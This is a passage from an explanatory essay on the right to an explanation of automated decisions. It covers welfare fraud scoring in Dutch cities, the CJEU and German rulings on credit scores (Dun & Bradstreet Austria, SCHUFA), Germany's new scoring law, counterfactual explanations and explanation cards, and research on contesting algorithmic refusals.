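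Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the idea of engineering fairness. A model that treats migrants and women equally on average may still treat migrant women badly, and migrant women in one district even worse. The published results give totals for only one characteristic at a time, so they cannot rule this out. He also questioned whether a city may judge people by what others did in the past. A readable formula doesn't answer that question. An applicant may fully understand from it that she was flagged because people with her number of addresses often made mistakes, and still think this doesn't justify going through her bank statements.

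The reply is that someone has to choose whom to investigate. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated applicants equally but intruded on all of them. Caseworkers who rely on experience also judge people by past cases, without recording how much weight they give each factor. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why Amsterdam held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. A random sample avoids profiling but finds fewer violations than a selection method that works. Neither city's model was much better than the alternative, so a random sample would have missed few additional violations.

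Benefit recipients may not accept scoring even with better safeguards. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of research on their views, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

Much of the objection concerns what happens to people after the model selects them. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. El Aazani and colleagues would allow profiling for re-examinations only under strict conditions and alongside random samples, and they reject low literacy as an input because it can be a proxy for origin. They would be more lenient if the city used the result to help people correct their forms, since people who read poorly are more likely to make mistakes and would benefit more from a visit meant to help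 them.

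## Refused credit in Austria and Germany, and the right to an explanation

Rotterdam's welfare recipients could not dispute their scores because the city never told them about the model. An Austrian woman, called CK in court papers, knew that a mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had run the check and found her not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, on what such firms have to explain.

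### CK's search for a reason

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to provide this information. The firm challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this explanation did not enable her to understand her score.

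That decision was final, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, decided that the firm had already disclosed enough, although the firm had added nothing since the judgment. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court listed what CK would need: the data about her, the formula, the value the firm gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to disclose a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the firm's explanation.

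There was good reason to check the information that the firm had sent CK. It included a score and showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The firm's account, however clear, apparently did not describe the actual decision.

### What the CJEU requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. However complex the calculation, a firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Because the description must cover what was actually applied, the firm has to explain to CK why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal. She is also entitled to the profile it prepared for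 the operator, if it never gave her that.

Sending CK the algorithm would not be enough, because the judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. She should receive an account that she can understand, which deals with opacity that comes from a lack of technical skill. She can also check her data through the general right of access. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let her test whether the account was true.

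The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not prescribe it.

Under the ruling, a firm that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot decide the result of that weighing in advance.

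All this applies only to automated decisions as defined in Article 22 of the GDPR, and credit bureaus used to argue that the bank made the decision, not them. The CJEU rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

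### Why SCHUFA won its appeals and lost its argument

SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, which is nearly every adult in Germany, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases in which people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25).

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one such case. In 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed to companies over the previous twelve months. Each score came with a probability that he would meet his obligations and a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history. The probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and the letter contained no explanation of the difference. The appeal court in Dresden ordered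 SCHUFA to tell him the weighting of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, or informative value.

The Federal Court set aside this order and those in the other three cases, and sent all four cases back to Dresden. The right to an explanation exists only if the score significantly affected the person, meaning that a company relied heavily on it when deciding on a contract. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether a company had done so. The Federal Court also found "most strongly" and "informative value" too vague for a court order, and let the claimants reword their requests. They may get nothing about the "base score", a general figure that SCHUFA says it calculates only for the consumer and never sends to companies.

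SCHUFA won, but the court's reasoning makes it easier for refused customers to win in future. A customer has to show that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six appeal courts had demanded more from customers. The Nuremberg court had put the whole burden of proof on the customer in a 2025 ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), on the ground that the bureau can't see how the bank makes its decisions either. It's true that neither of them can, but that rule would have left almost every refused customer without an explanation.

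Germany's top civil court also rejected SCHUFA's general claim of trade secrecy. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the bureau claimed that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. The judges replied that even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected, and that a court or authority must weigh the interests in each case, as the CJEU had said. A trade secret may therefore still limit what a particular customer learns.

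Where the right applies, the 2023 letter was inadequate. It gave each type of data a rating from "++" to "--". SCHUFA must also explain the criteria for these ratings, how it weighs the types of data against one another, and obvious puzzles such as the jump from 2.13% to 22.43%. It does not have to disclose a complex formula or each step of the calculation.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier proof but objects that people can examine the method only after it has harmed them. The objection has force because someone planning to apply for a mortgage can ask for her data in advance and correct a wrong entry, but she can't find out how much the entry matters until a lender has turned her down.

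### The new German scoring law

Section 37a of Germany's data protection act came into force on 20 November 2026, a month after the judgments. It requires anyone who creates such scores to disclose, on request, the data and criteria used, the weighting of those that influence the score most strongly, the informative value of the particular score, and the companies that received it. The section contains both phrases that the Federal Court had just found too vague for a court order. Statutes can be less precise than court orders, but a claimant who sues under this section will still have to specify the information she wants.

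The parliamentary committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), suggests expressing informative value as a Gini coefficient. In credit scoring this is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.80 gives a Gini of 0.60. AUC is the same ranking measure used in the diabetes tests. But the coefficient describes the whole model, so it can't show that one customer's score is unreliable because few people resemble her. The committee also recommends comparing her score with those of other parts of the population, which would at least show her where she stands relative to them.

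The law also bars the use of age, sex, name, address, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts in scores for automated decisions. Rijo reports that the data used for SCHUFA's disputed scores included date of birth, gender and the number of a person's addresses. SCHUFA has been moving to a new score with twelve criteria since the spring.

In return, section 37a adds a further exception to the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions. Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint decision by Germany's data protection authorities, confirms this. A customer may contest such a decision, state her view and have a human decide. The committee expects about 20,000 people a year to do so and allows companies 15 minutes for each case, including the reply.

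### Weighing data in a linear score and a kernel score

The weighing of data is easier to explain for some models than for others. It is fairly easy for the three-feature loan formula, in which one late payment counts as much as €1,600 of monthly income or four years in the job. These equivalences hold for every applicant and stay correct if the bank changes its units.

Even so, there is more than one answer to the question of what counts most. The table adds an invented figure for the typical spread of each feature among the bank's applicants:

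| Feature | Weight | Typical spread | Weight × spread, ignoring the sign | Share of this applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousand euros) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Late payments | +0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| Years in the job | −0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Years in the job do the most to separate applicants from one another but contribute the least to this applicant's score, so a bank could truthfully list them first or last. This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "most strongly" unless someone specifies how strength is measured.

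Suppose a bureau scores customers on two types of data, each scaled from 0 to 1, using the same kernel score as in the example of the four past patients, and a positive score again means refusal. For a customer at (0, ¼), a small change in the second type moves the score about three times as much as an equal change in the first. For a customer at (¼, 0), the reverse is true. As with the patients, even the direction of an effect varies, so no single statement of the weighting is true for every customer. The bureau would have to give each customer her own weights or publish an average that might not be accurate for any customer.

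It is also harder to explain why a kernel-based score has changed. With the loan formula, the total change splits exactly into the effects of the individual changes. If one late payment drops out of the record and the applicant earns €400 more, her score falls by 0.8 for the first change and 0.2 for the second. When a customer of the kernel bureau moves from (½, ½) to (1, 1), neither change alone raises the score, but the two together do, so the bureau attributes the whole rise to whichever change it counts second.

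Because complexity doesn't excuse the bureau from giving an explanation, it can't just reply that its model has no general weights. It could choose a simpler model or explain individual results in some other way, though the court in Dresden might not accept the latter. Neither the CJEU nor the Federal Court has required interpretable models, but their rulings make opaque ones harder to defend.

The easier a bank's score is to explain, the more of its trade secret an explanation reveals. Anyone who knows the rates at which the loan formula trades one input off against another, and knows one applicant exactly on the borderline, can reproduce every decision the bank makes. Explaining one customer's result from a kernel score with thousands of support vectors reveals very little. A court that weighs the bank's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation will have to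 decide whether a formula with three weights deserves much protection.

### The counterfactual proposal

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way round this conflict in their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The bank would keep its model secret and tell a refused applicant what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. They wanted this to help people understand a decision, contest it and see how to get a better one. To find the change, a program looks for the altered applicant x′ that solves

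min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f the bank's score, and y′ the score she needs. The squared term is a penalty for missing y′, and d(x, x′) measures the size of the change. In practice the program raises λ, the weight of the penalty, until the new score is close enough to y′, and looks for the smallest change that achieves this. The distance is usually

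d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of applicants from the median on feature k. Dividing by it makes euros comparable with years. Because the distance adds up absolute differences and not squares, the search tends to change a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes for a shorter letter.

The loan applicant scored 0.5 and needs 0. The distances here use the spreads in the table as the median absolute deviations. Another €1,000 of monthly income would bring her to 0, at a distance of 1. Removing a late payment would take her below 0, also at a distance of 1. Another two and a half years in her job would bring her to 0 at a distance of 0.5, so the program selects that change. The bank would write that it would have approved her if she had been in her job for three and a half years instead of one.

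The statement is true but poor advice. The bank counts late payments over the past two years, so if she pays on time from now on, both of hers will drop out of the count before the two and a half years are up, and she would be approved as soon as the first one does. The program changed her time in the job and held everything else fixed, which can't happen in reality.

The result also depends on the measure of distance, which the bank chooses. If the typical spread of years in the job were two years rather than five, that change would have a distance of 1.25, and the letter would mention her income or a late payment instead. The applicant would not know that another measure would have produced different advice.

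A counterfactual still has clear advantages as a legal explanation. It fits in one sentence, works for a kernel score as well as a linear one, and reveals only one point on the bank's decision boundary. It may satisfy the CJEU, which suggested something similar. It would probably not satisfy the German Federal Court by itself, because it does not show how the bureau rates each type of data or weighs one against another, and it may not reveal that an entry in the record was wrong.

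### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) accept that counterfactuals are useful but argue that people read more into them than they contain. In their example, a bank refuses credit to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She works out that if she earns $5,000 more a year and saves it, she will reach that balance at 34.

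Her plan relies on assumptions that the letter does not support. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that a higher income would not hurt her application, which the researchers call monotonicity. She also assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, which they call stability of the counterfactual. She may also assume that the bank gives similar applicants similar advice. A complicated model can violate all of these assumptions, and she cannot tell whether the bank's model does.

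To make an explanation card, the bank finds a range for each feature within which its advice remains valid, then puts these ranges into words. If f(x) ≥ t means approval, the advice x′ is stable when every applicant between some limits l and u on either side of it scores at least t. Günther and colleagues made a sample card for a decision tree trained on old German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to put aside 100 Deutschmarks, and states that any larger amount will also work as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the decision.

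The warning about the checking account is the best argument for the card. An applicant could easily have opened an account thinking it would help. Anyone who reads the warning, including the bank's staff, can also see a strange feature of the model.

Cards can also work for some kernel scores. In the four-example score, a customer at (0, 0) could receive a card saying that she would be approved if her first value rose above ½, as long as her second stayed below ½. This is correct for every value of both, and it shows the interaction between them, which the Shapley values did not. Cards suit the sample tree and this score because their boundaries run parallel to the axes. If the approved region were a circle, a card with an upper and a lower limit for each feature could describe only part of it, and with many features that part might be very small.

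Günther and colleagues want the cards to make the bank responsible for stating what an explanation implies, which the applicant now has to guess. But a card, like any counterfactual, can become invalid when the bank retrains its model, so she would also need to know how long the bank will honor it.

### Comparing explanation methods with the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has an explanation duty of its own in Article 86. Where a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly harms someone, the organisation using it must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, examined which explanation methods might help with this and the Act's other transparency duties. They chose ten that appear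 in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Four methods and four of the properties are shown here:

| Method | Includes only features the model uses | Omits no feature the model uses | Stable under small changes | Few features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Decision tree as a stand-in | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

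These scores are judgements, not measurements. The researchers asked ChatGPT for initial scores, then reviewed the literature and changed every one. They add that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set, and that a good result does not prove legal compliance.

Some of the ratings are open to dispute. SHAP's two fives are justified only for exact values, while many users rely on estimates from samples. Its four for stability is hard to reconcile with the view of Günther and colleagues that SHAP values can be too unstable to be informative when the model is complex. DiCE's low rating for stability is a practical problem for the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested, because DiCE starts its search at random and an applicant who asked twice could receive different advice.

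No method in the table explains the AI system's role in the decision, which is the first of the two things Article 86 requires. An attribution can list the main elements of a decision, but it can't show whether a loan officer considered the applicant's case or simply accepted the score. The bank has to supply that information from its own records.

### Duties on lenders in the EU and the United States

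Besides the GDPR, European applicants have, or will soon have, rights against the lender itself:

| Rule | When it applies to credit | Who must explain | Must the decision be fully automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | since 2018 | whoever made the automated decision, including a bureau | yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive | from 20 November 2026 | the lender | no |
| AI Act, Article 86 | in practice, probably from December 2027 | the organisation using the system | no |
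| US adverse action rules | for decades | the lender | no |

The revised Consumer Credit Directive covers credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data. An applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and can also give her own view and request a review. She does not have to prove that the score was decisive. EU countries had until November 2025 to pass the necessary laws, and Germany's took effect a year later, together with section 37a. The directive would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract paid month by month is not credit.

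The date from which Article 86 applies is less certain. A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) gives December 2027 as the date from which credit scoring counts as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone could argue that it applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, so an applicant would struggle to rely on it before credit scoring counts as high-risk. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for loans it may add little to the directive.

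In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application either to give the specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender may not merely say that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. The two can disagree. Suppose that people who narrowly got a loan from the bank earn €3,200 a month on average, with 1.5 late payments and one year in the job, while the averages for all applicants are €4,000, one late payment and six years. The refused applicant's shortfalls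 are:

| Factor | Against those who just passed | Against all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Late payments | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Years in the job | 0 | 1.0 |

The first method gives late payments as the main reason and does not mention her job. The second puts her short time in the job first. Both letters would be accurate, but they would lead her to try to change different things. Both methods also need a separate number of points for each factor, which a kernel score does not provide. A lender using a kernel model would have to get the points from a feature attribution, which involves choices of its own.

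The American applicant still has a considerable advantage over CK because she gets the reasons, or at least a notice that she can have them, with the refusal. CK was still in court more than five years after winning a final judgment.

### The fine on Uber

European authorities can also punish firms directly, though the largest recent example does not involve credit. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority acted on complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. The drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

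The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions that the GDPR forbids and for telling drivers too little about them. A clearer explanation would have fixed only the second violation, because drivers would still have lost their income through decisions made without a human. Uber has ended the violations and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

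## A loan applicant who believes the refusal was a mistake

Suppose the loan applicant who scored 0.5 would have repaid her loan in full. European law may entitle her to an explanation, but she wants the bank to reverse its decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what she would need for that. It distinguishes recourse, which a person seeks when she accepts that the bank judged her correctly, from contestability, which applies when she believes the bank misjudged her as she is now. A letter advising her to stay in her job for another two and a half years helps only with recourse.

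### Two ways to misjudge an applicant

The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe the future, so it relies on probabilities. Say that it lends to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Let x be the applicant's true features and p(x) the share of people with those features who repay. The bank knows neither exactly. It has a record x̃, which may contain mistakes, and a model p̂, which estimates p. So there are two decisions to compare:

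what her features warrant: approve if p(x) > 0.8

what the bank does: approve if p̂(x̃) > 0.8

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "epistemically contestable" if these two differ, and "normatively contestable" if the decision misjudges what the person would actually have done. A refusal can be wrong in either sense without being wrong in the other:

| | She would repay | She would default |
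|---|---|---|
| 90% of people with her features repay | misjudges her and her features | misjudges only her features |
| 70% of people with her features repay | misjudges only her | correct in both senses |

"Normative" here refers to the bank's own goal. The researchers leave aside whether the 80% threshold is fair and whether the bank should use a particular feature at all, because most disputes never reach a court and a bank is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own principles.

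The applicant's strongest ground for reversal would be that the bank misjudged her, but this is also the hardest to prove. Nobody can observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid, whereas a student accused of cheating can produce drafts of an essay she has already written. The bank can also reply that an 80% threshold always turns away some people who would have repaid, and that it accepted this when it chose the threshold.

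### What an explanation can prove

Many researchers expect explanations to help people challenge decisions by exposing those that conflict with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the old German credit data. They trained a decision tree of unlimited depth, then searched for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. She had asked for a loan of 1,344, and the model would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, although most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get.

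If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal. The researchers prove that even if the applicant is right that the two deserve the same decision, we can infer only that the model made an error somewhere near her application.

Their proof uses a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals x, and the bank approves anyone above ½. The model's estimate is 2x up to ½ and 2 − 2x beyond it, so it rises and then falls when it should keep rising. The table includes Anchors, a method that looks for a rule under which the model almost always makes the same decision about people similar to the applicant:

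| Applicant | Explanation | Error nearby | Decision about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2, refused | counterfactual: approved at 0.26 | the approval at 0.26 | correct |
| x = 0.6, approved | LIME: a higher x lowers the estimate | the estimate at 0.55 is 0.9 | correct |
| x = 0.55, approved | Anchors: approved anywhere from just above 0.25 to 0.75 | the approval at 0.49 | correct |

Each explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, yet each applicant got the right decision. In the LIME example, every decision within 0.1 of the applicant is correct and only the estimates are inaccurate. Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so finding one nearby is little evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. If the intuition is wrong, the conflict may not indicate any error. For example, a bank can justifiably treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, however similar they are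 otherwise.

The argument is less secure for Anchors. Suppose everyone with a certain amount in savings deserves a loan, and the refused applicant has that amount. Then her own features warrant a loan, so the error concerns her. The example in the table avoids this problem because its rule, that anyone below ½ should be refused, doesn't cover an applicant at 0.55. The gap in the argument matters little in practice, because few such rules hold without exception, since large debts, for example, can outweigh large savings.

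The woman who asked for 1,344 also has more grounds to challenge the refusal than the proof implies. If the bank agrees that a larger loan is never safer, it can't defend both decisions. It has to approve the smaller loan or admit that approving the larger one would have been a mistake. It could still refuse both, but she would at least have forced it to take a position. She could also easily get around the refusal by applying for 1,382.

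Her best complaint may be about the model as a whole. It classified about 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%. It wrongly refused about 37 of the 140 good borrowers in the test set. No explanation of her own refusal would include these test results.

### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing the refusal. One is disagreement among models when the bank has no reason to prefer one over another. If the bank retrains its model with a different random starting point or slightly different settings, it will usually get another model that is about as accurate. The two can still disagree about particular people, as the equally accurate diabetes classifiers did. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

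Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve her. If her features warrant approval, 60 of the models are wrong about her. If they warrant refusal, 40 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, that chance is at least

min(share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

The 40% describes the draw of a model before anyone knows what it decides. It is not the probability that her refusal was a mistake. Once the bank has drawn a model that refuses her, the refusal is either warranted or not, and we can't tell from the theorem which is more likely.

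The formula also does not show whether most of the models would approve or refuse the applicant. It gives 1% whether 99 of the 100 models would approve her or only one would. Her case is far better if 99 would, so it would help an applicant to ask for the share of models that would have approved her. Even a share of 99% would not prove that the refusal was a mistake, because all the models learned from the same past borrowers and may have the same fault.

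The bank also has to choose the comparison models at random and without looking at her features. Otherwise either side could keep training models until enough of them gave the desired answer. Disagreement among the models can't always lead to a reversal, because if the bank lent to everyone whom any of its 100 models approved, it would in effect have lowered its threshold. It would be better for a loan officer to examine the case when the split is close.

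### Wrong data about the person

The applicant's simplest challenge is that the bank's record of her is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that she can contest a refusal if she can show what her true features are and the model would have approved her with them. The proof makes the strong assumption that the model's decision based on her true features would be correct, but the bank can hardly dispute this while it relies on the model.

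The three-feature loan formula shows which corrections would matter:

| Correction to the record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | refuse |
| One late payment was someone else's | −0.3 | approve |
| Income is €3,600, not €3,000 | 0.2 | refuse |
| She has been in her job for 2.5 years, not one | 0.2 | refuse |
| Both income and years in the job | −0.1 | approve |

An applicant who tested the last two errors separately would conclude that neither affected the decision, although together they did. She therefore needs to see her whole record and rerun the model with several corrections at once. The researchers call this "what-if access", in which a person chooses a limited number of alternative inputs and learns the model's output for each. It would also have helped the diabetes patient, who could have inferred from the exact Shapley values that correcting a wrong entry would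 change nothing.

### Facts that the score leaves out

A record can be accurate but omit something important. Suppose 100 past borrowers had the same three features as the applicant and 70 of them repaid. If the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, it is right to refuse her on those features. But she can show that both of her late payments happened because her employer paid her wages late. If 20 of the 100 borrowers were in the same position and 18 of them repaid, her chance of repaying is 90% and the bank should approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues call evidence like hers "overruling evidence".

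They defend it with the philosophical principle that a decision should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the proof counts wrong refusals and wrong approvals equally, so it holds only if the bank's threshold is 50%.

At 80% the result can be the opposite. Take 100 applicants who look alike, 82 of whom would repay. The bank approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. It then learns a fact that divides them into two groups of 50, with repayment rates of 94% and 70%. It refuses the second group, 35 of whom would have repaid, and still lends to three people in the first group who will default. Wrong decisions rise from 18 to 38.

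The extra fact still leaves the bank better off. A threshold of 80% makes sense if a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a sound loan. Measured in units of those earnings, its losses fall from 72 to 47. But 35 creditworthy people lose loans they would otherwise have received. An applicant who contests a refusal avoids this danger by submitting only facts that favour her, though the bank may reasonably ask her for others.

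Banks seldom have records of how often people with late wages repay, so in most cases nobody could calculate the 90%. The applicant has to persuade a loan officer that her circumstances matter, and the researchers call this a negotiation. It could be short, given the 15 minutes the German parliamentary committee allowed for each case.

### When a counterfactual supports a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between evidence that is enough to overturn a decision and evidence that is enough to start a review, and require only the second. By this lower standard, the woman who could have borrowed 1,382 but not 1,344 would probably have enough evidence for a review. Explanations can therefore help applicants contest a decision even if Freiesleben and colleagues are right that they rarely prove it wrong.

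When the complaint is discrimination, Huang and Grote agree with the inventors of counterfactual explanations that these explanations can support a challenge. A woman who learns that the bank would have approved a man with exactly the same record has grounds to demand a review, even if she doesn't understand the model.

She is unlikely to learn from the bank's letter whether discrimination affected the refusal. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for small changes the applicant could make, but she can't change the features most relevant to discrimination, such as sex or race. The bank could meet a duty to provide a counterfactual with a true statement about her income, without revealing whether her sex affected the decision.

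A model might also approve an applicant only if both her race and her sex were different, so changing either alone would not reverse the refusal. The number of combinations to check grows quickly, from seven with three suspect features to 1,023 with ten.

Counterfactuals are less useful against other errors. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model flags as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the pattern didn't apply to him. They also imagine a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is wrong in the bank's files. She would discover this only if the counterfactual happened to include the ratio, so Huang and Grote sensibly conclude that the bank should just ask her to check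 her record.

They mainly propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the subject and has seen earlier challenges. This would prevent the bank from choosing only harmless counterfactuals. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and that people could use the answers to copy the model or infer private data.

### A right to query the system

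Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, turns a similar idea into a detailed legal proposal. Anyone who received an adverse decision could ask within 30 days to test the version of the system that made it. She would have 50 queries, and standard tests for features such as age and sex would use 10 to 15 of them. She would see scores but not the model itself. Any of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

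- a change that should be irrelevant reverses the decision
- such a change moves her by more than 15 percentile points
- it moves her by more than five points when she is within ten of the threshold
- at least three changes show a pattern typical of discrimination

The organisation would then have to justify the difference. It might succeed, because people can disagree about which changes should be irrelevant. The thresholds are only starting points, and Stewart expects regulators to adjust them.

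The limit of 50 queries is meant to stop people from reconstructing the model, but it would not protect a simple one. A linear score with n features has n weights and a constant, so n + 1 well-chosen queries reveal all of them. Four queries would be enough for the loan formula, and 50 for a formula with 49 features. Like a duty to explain, the right would therefore expose simple models most, unless the system returned only decisions or rounded scores.

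To show that access to evidence matters, Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, an official finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won one of 11. The quality of the explanation made little difference:

| Explanation | Won with evidence | Won without evidence |
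|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

The pattern fits the argument, but it can't show that access to evidence wins cases. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong, as Stewart admits. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a well-founded complaint could itself count as access. One person coded every case, 17 of the 28 cases without access were still undecided, and the number of cases lost without access is 10 in one table and 12 in another.

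Six of the cases that plaintiffs lost despite having evidence involved online platforms. These plaintiffs had examined the algorithms in detail, but their evidence didn't help because American law shields platforms from liability for content that users post.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people in Europe much of this evidence. They note that it lets people contest automated decisions and state their view, and that one of its recitals calls for measures to correct inaccurate data. Their argument seems optimistic, at least for queries, since the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list in CK's case.

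### Justification in place of explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. He compares a bank to a judge. People expect a judgment to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe how the judge's neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert also can't simply write that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to defend the refusal in its own words.

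To justify the refusal, the bank might give the dates of the applicant's two late payments, cite its lending rules, and explain why two late payments in two years outweigh her income. She could then argue that one payment wasn't hers, that the rules don't apply to payments delayed by late wages, or that the bank ignored part of her income. An attribution of +1.6 for late payments would let her make at most the first argument, and only if the bank also told her which payments it counted.

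But a justification can be convincing and have nothing to do with how the system reached its decision. Suppose a kernel model refused her because of an unusual combination of features. The employee writing the refusal letter could cite the late payments on her record because they sound like a good reason. If she then proved that one of them wasn't hers, the bank might rerun the model, get the same result and write a new justification. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft such letters, though he warns that they may present false information as fact. They would also make it easier to produce convincing reasons for any decision.

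The bank should therefore have to show that the stated reasons affected the decision. The CJEU's demand for the principles "actually applied" lends some support to this, and what-if access would let the applicant check whether they did. Górski goes too far when he calls justifiability the only path to genuine transparency. He draws on studies in which lawyers struggled with technical explanations, but he does not test whether consumers make better use of a legal justification.

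### How people respond to an explanation

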